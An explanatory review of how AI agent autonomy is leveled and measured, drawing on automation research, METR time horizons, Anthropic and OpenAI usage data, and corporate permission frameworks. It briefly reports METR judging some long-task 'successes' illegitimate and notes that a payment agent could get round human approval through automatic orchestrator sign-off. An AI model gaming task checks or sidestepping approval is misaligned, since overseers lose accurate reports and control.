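Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person finds out. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents doesn't make these distinctions, because an observer at its top level can always read a log.

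In 1995, Endsley and Kiris proposed a shorter scale of five levels, which Choudhuri and colleagues adapted for their survey of developers. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people with an intermediate level of automation understood the situation better than people with full automation, and took over more easily when the automation failed.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that a machine can help at four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the invoice system, the reading agent gathers information, the matching and fraud agents analyse it, the orchestrator chooses whether to pay, and the payment agent sends the money. A company could fully automate the first two stages and leave the choice to a clerk.

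Like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles, the stages don't always let us rank systems. One system might analyse invoices entirely by itself but never recommend a payment, while another helps a little with both.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 as the standard J3016. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. At level 4 it no longer needs a driver in those conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. A system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on its measured performance, so a level 3 label doesn't show how well drivers take over when signaled.

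### How agent scales adapted the car levels

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases six levels on J3016, the driving-automation standard, for AI agents that manage, prepare and analyse data. People had used the term "data agent" both for simple chatbots and for systems that planned whole analyses, much as they had once called very different cars "self-driving".

Suppose a company wants to know which suppliers have billed it twice. At L0 an analyst does all the work. At L1 an agent suggests a database query, which the analyst runs and checks. At L2 the agent runs the query itself and corrects its errors, but the analyst plans the steps. At L3 the agent plans the whole analysis under supervision. At L4 the agent works unsupervised and finds problems to investigate without being asked. At L5 it invents new methods of analysis.

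The data agent scale uses the same level numbers as the scale for cars, but its upper levels measure inventiveness as well as independence. A level 5 car only has to drive in all conditions, whereas an L5 data agent must advance the state of the art. Two assessors could therefore agree that an agent needs no supervision but disagree about whether its method is new. OpenAI's levels combine the two qualities in a similar way, placing "Innovators" above "Agents".

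*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out a medical scale with only three levels, drawing on scales for self-driving cars, surgical robots and earlier agents. At level 1, an agent might draft a report, but a clinician confirms every decision. At level 2, it divides up a task and uses tools by itself, and a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At level 3, it handles everything from checking the quality of a scan to scheduling the follow-up, and calls a person only for exceptions. According to the survey, no current system fully reaches level 3.

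It gives teams of diagnostic agents as an example of level 2 because a clinician can overrule them, however many agents there are. The top level is called "fully autonomous", but an agent at that level may still call for help, so it is closer to a level 3 or 4 car than to a level 5 one.

The data and medical surveys use their levels mainly to organise published research, and neither tests whether an agent's level predicts how well people supervise it. The evidence on that question comes from research on older automation.

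### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

More automation may help while it works but cause more trouble when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. For example, an accounts manager who leaves all invoice matching to an agent might process thousands more invoices each month, then struggle to match them by hand when the agent breaks down.

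*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main test of the lumberjack effect, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means a higher level of automation, a later stage or both. The tasks included monitoring industrial processes and air traffic.

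Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the results, and counted two results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With ties, the usual formula is

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *R*)

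Here *C* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. *A* is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and *R* is the number not tied on results. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do better with the highest than with the other two, which are tied on results. Then *C* is 2, *D* is 0, *A* is 3 and *R* is 2, so *τ* is 2/√6, or 0.82. It would be 0.82 however much better people did with the highest degree.

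| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average *τ* with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is how well people know what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but individual experiments varied widely. Four of the 12 workload experiments found no relationship between automation and workload, and two found that more automation made the work feel harder.

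The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose the action. The average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. People may keep track of a system better when they have to choose what it does. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure manual performance after a failure. The result justifies further study, but it does not reliably estimate what happens when a company moves from the first kind of automation to the second.

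### Nuclear control rooms

Most of the people in these experiments were students. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that results from students with a few hours of training may not apply to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two.

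These four experiments can't show that the trade-off disappears with experience. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. The experiment in which automation made routine performance worse had six participants.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test of eight crews of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. The crews followed a procedure by hand and with three degrees of computer support. During the procedure, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to compensate. More automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well the crews responded. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts it should fall.

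Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test because the valve had failed, not the computer support. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators reported more difficulty working with the automation as its degree increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Finally, eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference.

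Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last objection by adding data from two more scenarios, and still found no significant effect on speed or performance. They also argued that automation often fails because something it relies on, such as a sensor, is faulty, even though the software works as designed. Faults like this have caused aircraft crashes. An invoice agent would face a similar problem if the bank's system confirmed a payment that never went through.

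The stuck valve is therefore a realistic failure, but not a failure of the support system. A computer that helps a crew follow a procedure may help the crew deal with a stuck valve, but could still leave them unprepared if the computer itself failed. The experiment limits how widely the lumberjack effect applies but does not refute it.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reanalysed earlier simulator studies. In one study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when crews had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect how people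 handled failures. Most participants in that study were engineers who worked alone, not operators in crews.

A third study raises more doubt about assigning levels. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classifications from records of how often, and for how long, automatic devices and people had acted. None of the formulas they tried matched the experts' judgement, and a given scenario could get almost any level depending on the formula. Counting an invoice system's automatic actions could cause the same problem. Reading 100 invoices might count as 100 automatic actions, while a manager's decision to stop all payments would count as one manual action.

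Some research on complex work does support the promised benefits of automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal operation and disruptions. Performance also varied least between participants at the highest level, though this doesn't necessarily mean they performed well.

### Drivers with time on their hands

Research on cars suggests that the effect of an automation level depends partly on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, compared adaptive cruise control, which controls only a car's speed, with highly automated driving, in which the car does most of the driving. With either system, drivers who were also busy with something else had poorer situation awareness than people driving manually. Adaptive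 cruise control still requires drivers to watch the road, however, while highly automated driving lets them turn to other things.

Results for partially automated cars are less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and in some their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

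Two managers with the same invoice system might differ in the same way. One might use the time it saves to check a sample of small payments, and the other to run a second department. The first would probably notice a faulty fraud agent sooner.

### Should designers drop levels?

Some critics object to using levels at all. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The board thought levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together, and implied that a system would stay at one level for a whole mission. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presents the three-facet framework the board wanted instead. One facet is scope of control, because a pilot, a mission commander and a general need different things from the same system.

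"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" (Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, 2013) lists as its first two myths that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. Another is that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate. A machine might be able to act without instructions but still depend on people to recognise when its goal no longer makes sense. A single number for its autonomy would hide that dependence.

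Some users have also rejected levels because of practical experience. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that gave pilots rigid levels of automation to follow. Pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, and the possible combinations didn't fit a single order from low to high automation. Several of the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

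Jamieson and Skraaning also criticise the SAE scale for excluding features such as automatic emergency braking, even though its definition of driving includes control of the car's speed. A car that automatically brakes to avoid a pedestrian doesn't gain a level, however much safety this adds. A scale for invoice systems could have a similar gap if an automatic stop on suspicious payments didn't affect a system's level.

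Kaber, whose position paper opened the 2018 debate, accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results but wanted to refine the levels rather than discard them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued that levels are handy, that human-factors researchers have nothing better to give designers, and that SAE's adoption of a scale shows they are useful. Kaber called for finer distinctions and more realistic experiments, and said the modelling of levels was still in its infancy. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that this work had already been going on for 65 years.

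Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach, arguing that simpler and more detailed versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. A simple version might be only a rule that designers should be careful when a machine starts choosing actions. More detailed versions could include other influences, such as how clearly the machine shows what it is doing.

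The two sides want to use levels for different purposes. The meta-analysis gives some support for using them to warn designers about a risk, but much less for using them to predict how a particular crew will perform, which is what Jamieson and Skraaning want from a design model. SAE's adoption of levels shows that an industry can agree on terms, but not that the terms predict accidents. Zhu, Wang and colleagues write that the car levels have proved effective in clarifying accountability and guiding engineering, but even if they have, levels for data agents would need their own evidence.

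### From one operator to many agents

The experiments mostly paired one person, or one crew, with one automated system. Designers of multi-agent workflows could still test whether it helps to automate analysis but not choice. In the invoice system, the fraud agent could report its findings and a clerk could decide whether to reject the invoice. The clerk would keep some practice in judging fraud, which might help if the agent failed. This would also add time to every invoice, and the experiments don't show whether the benefit would justify the extra time.

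The airlines' experience is also relevant because agents, like autopilot features, can work in many combinations. A company may have the matching agent running alone one day and the payment agent waiting for approval the next. A record of what each agent is allowed to do would be more useful to the manager than a single level for the whole system.

The older research offers little help in deciding how to organise the agents. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one "meta-agent" that represents them all, and whether one operator should talk to the agents or the whole crew should share the job. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. A meta-agent resembles an orchestrator, which would give the accounts manager less to follow but might omit an important report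 from one worker.

Failures can also be harder to notice than in the experiments, where the automation often stopped. If the matching agent starts accepting the wrong orders, the payment agent will keep paying and the orchestrator will keep reporting finished work. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argues for studying automation failures within systems of several people and several machine components. Such a study could measure how long it takes someone to find the faulty agent and how well people do its work by hand.

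The lumberjack effect also may not apply when an agent's user is another agent. The usual explanations are that people stop paying attention and lose practice. An orchestrator may miss a worker's error for other reasons, such as lacking information or having the same weaknesses as the worker. Giving it more approvals wouldn't necessarily keep it alert, and could fill its history with material that makes the next error harder to spot.

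Researchers could test some of these differences by having accounts staff supervise either one agent or five, with the same tools, permissions and approval rules. After a few weeks of normal work, the researchers would introduce the same matching error into both systems and block real payments. If the staff with five agents took longer to find the error, the number of agents would matter even at the same level of autonomy.

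## Measuring agents' independence directly

A researcher who ran that experiment with accounts staff would also want to know how much the agents did by themselves, which a level such as "approver" indicates only roughly. Some organisations now publish measurements in hours, percentages or steps, which can show smaller differences than levels can.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, the organisation that investigated the ExploitGym incident, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

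METR first pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR then connects the model to tools and runs it six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones. It can be written as

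*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. If both figures lie on one curve, *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 2/3, which gives these predictions:

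| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |

A company that needs 99% of its payments to be right therefore learns little from the 12-hour figure. The 44-second figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

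The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. OpenAI reported how often its researchers had to step in on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that took the agents that long.

An agent with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks of roughly that length. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the first group in advance could leave those tasks to the agent.

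### The latest horizons and their errors

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

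METR needed longer tasks because models could already do most of the old ones, and it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old test had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

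Errors in the human times affect the horizon directly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

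Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The November update added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Settling a dispute with a supplier over poor work is closer to these new tasks than to the standard ones, which resemble checking an invoice total.

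### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people actually give agents, which a time horizon can't measure. It draws on records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

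| User's experience | Lets the agent act without approval | Interrupts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New | About 20% of sessions | 5% of turns |
| Experienced | More than 40% of sessions | About 9% of turns |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic suggests that they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This kind of supervision doesn't fit well on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an approver signs off on actions and an observer can only switch the agent off. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

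Claude Code itself also limits how long it works alone. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic doesn't know whether these were the right moments to stop.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic also compares the length of these turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weak support, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because a model might finish a five-hour human task in a 20-minute turn, and a faster model would have shorter turns without being less independent.

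The API records cover more kinds of work but show less of each job. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones. The true figures for human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes saw it where there was none.

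Claude also rated the autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and sending meeting reminders 7.6. Anthropic set no criteria for the individual numbers and uses them only to compare actions, so a company can't tell from a score of 8 what supervision to provide.

Some supervision doesn't appear in these records. In the invoice system, the approval rule is in the payment tool, so Anthropic might see a request to pay €14,500 but not the manager's later approval. The records also cover only Anthropic's models, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it.

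### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI has measured its researchers' reliance on agents partly in agent-workdays. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so four agents running for six hours each make three agent-workdays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. By October, the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

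Running time is easy to count but is a poor measure of results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. Two agents that exchanged pointless messages nonstop for a week would add 42 agent-workdays to the total.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as AI that does clearly specified research while people direct it, even when the same work would keep a skilled person busy for a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, and neither does level 3 on OpenAI's five-level scale. It also allows people to help. Between January and July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

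An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed. The success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents do worse on work that is hard to check, as METR's judgement tasks suggest, this exclusion makes them look more successful than they are.

In November OpenAI published rates for tasks that agents completed with no help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
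|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to serve models to users. A single autonomy level for "research agents" would hide this difference.

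OpenAI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may have improved less than the table suggests. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 20 for monitoring and 80 for serving code. At the rates above, agents complete about 36. If the researchers later delegate 60 for monitoring and 40 for serving code, the same agents complete about 57. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could give new agents the tasks researchers delegated in March.

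Anthropic's figure for its own research sounds similar, but it measures the share of work that Claude "led". According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share could rise because models improve, staff trust them more, or both.

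### Tests and real work

OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably below four hours. METR's figure for models of the same generation is about 40 hours, counting a working week as five eight-hour days. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success, using METR horizons estimated from other benchmark scores. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

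The gap means that an employer can't assume a horizon from METR's tests applies in its own office, though it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a person who has never seen the project should be able to do them in the stated time. A researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations or on code that only the team understands. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also tested six models on real tasks, from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

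### Counting steps instead of hours

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* measures the difficulty of a task by its number of steps. Its researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, object that human working time depends partly on the ability of the people being timed. Counting an agent's clicks has a similar problem, because one agent may need ten clicks where another runs a single command. They therefore use software to group an agent's actions into small steps that each have a purpose, such as "change the colour theme". A task's complexity *k* is the number of these steps. An agent's autonomy is then

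autonomy = max {*k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H*}

where *SR*(*k*) is its success rate on tasks with *k* steps and *H* is the success rate the user requires.

To check whether tasks with more steps are more complex, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of tasks at neighbouring levels and asked which was more complex. Its answers matched the step count in 82.6% of comparisons. Guessing would match in about 50%, so the step count tracks the model's judgments of complexity, though imperfectly. The model judged only the descriptions, so a stronger check would be to test whether agents fail more often as the number of steps rises.

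The researchers found that agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks when the work involved finding information or coordinating with others. This is a problem for the formula, which takes the highest level an agent passes even if the agent fails a lower one. Suppose an invoice agent succeeds at 90% of one-step tasks, 70% of two-step tasks and 85% of three-step tasks. If the required success rate, *H*, is 80%, the formula gives the agent an autonomy of 3, although a company couldn't rely on it for two-step tasks.

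The measure may be most useful for deciding how to divide work. If an agent falls below 80% on a whole task, the researchers recommend splitting the task into simpler parts that it can do reliably. This could help a company design a workflow, if the company also tests whether the parts work together.

### Ability, use and supervision

These quantities can't replace one another, because they measure different things.

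| Quantity | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Ability | Few long tasks, or wrong human times |
| Number of steps | Ability | Steps that differ in difficulty |
| OpenAI's success rates | Ability at delegated work | A change in which tasks people delegate |
| Length of Claude Code's turns | Use | The speed of the model |
| Agent-workdays | Use | Agents that run without achieving anything |
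| Approvals and interruptions | Supervision | People who approve without checking |

A single change can move these measures in opposite directions. If a company gave its invoice system a faster and better model, the time horizon would rise but turns might get shorter. If the manager then decided to approve every payment, supervision would increase but the time horizon would stay the same.

### Setting cut-offs

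An assessor could turn time horizons into levels by choosing boundaries, for instance at 1, 8 and 40 hours. These would be more exact than a definition such as "systems that can take actions", but the measurement errors are large relative to the levels. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers three of the four levels. At 80% success, Metavert gives METR's interval for the best public models as 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, which still covers two. The assessor would need a rule for such cases, perhaps assigning each system the lowest level its interval reaches.

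The definition would have to specify the test version too. In March, METR (2026) reported a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An unchanged model could have fallen from 9 hours to 7.2, and so dropped a level. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would also climb from the 8-hour boundary to the 40-hour one in just over eight months.

Spacing the boundaries between levels at equal ratios doesn't make the steps equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A boundary at 10 minutes would separate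 systems that hardly differ.

Even exact boundaries between levels would be arbitrary unless something important changed at them. A company could look for the point at which an agent makes so few wrong payments that a manager no longer needs to approve each one. It would have to test the agent on the company's own invoices and count the cost of each mistake, since paying a criminal €14,000 is worse than paying a real supplier a day late. The level should also include how much help the agent had. A manager would learn more from "correct on 99% of invoices, with a person approving 5% of them" than from "level 4".

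### Teams of agents

None of these measurements shows how independent a whole team is. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split up. If an invoice takes a clerk ten minutes, 100 invoices are a ten-minute task done 100 times, not a task of almost 17 hours. This makes sense for measuring how well a model keeps track of a long job, but a workflow that divides thousands of small jobs among agents could save a company years of work without having a long time horizon.

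Turns can even get shorter when a team of agents does more work. If five subagents each search for ten minutes at the same time, the turn lasts about ten minutes, although the agents have done 50 minutes of work in total. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once, and more than two thirds of its researchers had an average daily peak of at least four. But a peak of four could be an orchestrator with three workers or four agents on unrelated jobs.

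The step count leaves out how much the parts of a task depend on each other, because the researchers couldn't reliably estimate this from task descriptions. Ten separate searches can therefore be rated as complex as ten steps that each need the previous result. But Kim and colleagues found that whether a team of agents helps depends largely on this difference.

Anthropic has a more basic problem, because it can't reliably link separate API requests to one job. A customer's agents for reading, matching and paying invoices may look like three unrelated users of Claude. The company that runs the workflow is in a better position to measure the agents' independence. It could give every invoice a number that all the agents record, then log each handoff, correction and human decision. It could then count how many invoices went from email to payment with no human involvement, and how many of those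 payments were right.

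## How companies and regulators use levels

A company has to decide what an agent may do before it has months of logs to judge the agent by. Some companies use a level scale to decide, and some researchers want certifiers and courts to use one too.

### ExxonMobil's two ratings

In the framework that Zheng and colleagues published in July 2026, a system's capability level sets an upper limit on its permission level.

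| Capability | What the system can do | Highest permission | What people do at that permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called | A1, "hands on" | Run each task themselves, calling the agent |
| C2 | Help people make decisions | A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice and carry it out |
| C3 | Plan and complete a task that people define | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise the agent's actions |
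| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand |
| C5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | A5, "mind off" | Set policies |

A review goes through these steps:

1. Rate the system's capability.
2. Look up the highest permission for that capability.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable at that permission, considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse it, who is accountable and what safeguards exist.
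4. If the risk is too high, move down a level and ask again.
5. If it is too high even at A1, redesign the system before deploying it.

For step 3, ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaires from a review process it had already run for two years. The levels organise the decision, but its outcome depends mostly on those questionnaires.

The agents that find and repair gaps in drilling data are at C4 as a group, so their review starts at A4, where nobody would approve individual repairs. Some repairs run a job that fills in missing records, and a bad job could corrupt data that other programs use, lower its quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. ExxonMobil would not accept these risks on a platform that production depends on, so it chose A3, where a supervisor approves consequential repairs, monitors the results and can step in.

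Zheng and colleagues consider A3 acceptable because people can check the results against known data, each agent reasons in only a few steps, and repairs are reversible. The software also limits how often the agents can repeat a step and keeps a record that nobody can alter. The company could instead run the same system at A2, where the agents would only recommend repairs, and move it up later without rating its capability again.

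Repairs are less reversible than claimed. If a repair lowers the quality of the data and nobody notices for a month, engineers can restore the records but can't undo the decisions already based on the bad data.

ExxonMobil's assistant for oil-field engineers is at C3 but has permission only for A2. The engineers deal with about 20,000 field reports a year and often have nothing to check the assistant's conclusions against. Mistakes in sizing equipment are hard to undo once the equipment is down a well, so the assistant only advises the people who take action.

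The two deployments show that a company can apply the framework and give reasons that a reviewer could challenge. They are weaker evidence for Zheng and colleagues' claim that it manages risk effectively, because the paper reports no error rates, no comparison with a higher permission and no ratings from a second team. Both systems also ended up below the limit set by their capability, so a risk review alone might have reached the same decisions. ExxonMobil could learn more from its own records by counting the repairs that supervisors rejected at A3 and working out how many would have caused damage.

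### Levels for each kind of action

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how several other companies set permissions. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, sorts the IT requests its own agent receives into three tiers by considering how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

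Tier 1 covers about 60% of requests, including password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. In tier 2, which covers another 30%, the agent finds the cause of a problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent takes no part in tier 3, which covers the remaining 10% and includes security changes. Dayos saves $121,000 a year on licences for its old ticketing software, but the case study gives no error rate for any tier.

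The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts AI agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top may need a review of their architecture and further tests. A higher number means more freedom for the agent at MSD but less at Dayos, so a supplier working for both would have to remember which way each scale runs.

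*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends a table with one row for each workflow and a separate level for each kind of action in it. An agent that removes fraudulent emails might read every mailbox by itself but need approval to delete anything. Each row also names the person accountable for the agent's actions and the date the permission expires. For the invoice system, the row might allow payments of up to €10,000 until 31 March, name the accounts manager as the accountable person, and require a new decision if the model changes.

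### Autonomy certificates

ExxonMobil, Dayos and MSD set levels for their own use. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that other companies and other agents could rely on a level too. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, as long as it is independent of the developer.

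The developer gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent will not exceed a certain level. The idea comes from safety cases, in which engineers argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. For a level 4 invoice agent, the case might include the code that blocks unapproved payments and the records of several hundred trial runs.

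The issuer then tests the agent privately. If the agent behaves as the developer claimed, the issuer grants the certificate. If not, the issuer asks the developer to revise the agent, the case or both. The developer has to renew the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, although the issuer could review minor changes faster.

An upper limit is hard to establish by testing. If an agent asks for approval before all 300 payments in a test, it could still skip the request up to 1% of the time (with 95% confidence). For a company that pays 10,000 invoices a year, that could mean up to 100 unapproved payments. Code that holds every payment until someone approves it is better evidence, provided the agent has no other way to send money. IMDA similarly prefers access controls to written instructions telling a model what not to do.

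An agent's level doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can't. The two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to succeed.

They also expect certificates to help developers choose agents that work well together, for instance by avoiding a team in which every agent waits for instructions. But a certificate gives only the highest level an agent may reach. An agent with a level 4 certificate might behave like a level 2 agent and ask its user for help at every step, so a developer would also need to know its usual behaviour.

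### A certificate for each agent

Certifying all five agents in the invoice system would not guarantee that a person approves any payment. The payment agent's user is the orchestrator, so the agent could comply with a level 4 certificate by getting automatic approval from the orchestrator, and the manager would never see an invoice.

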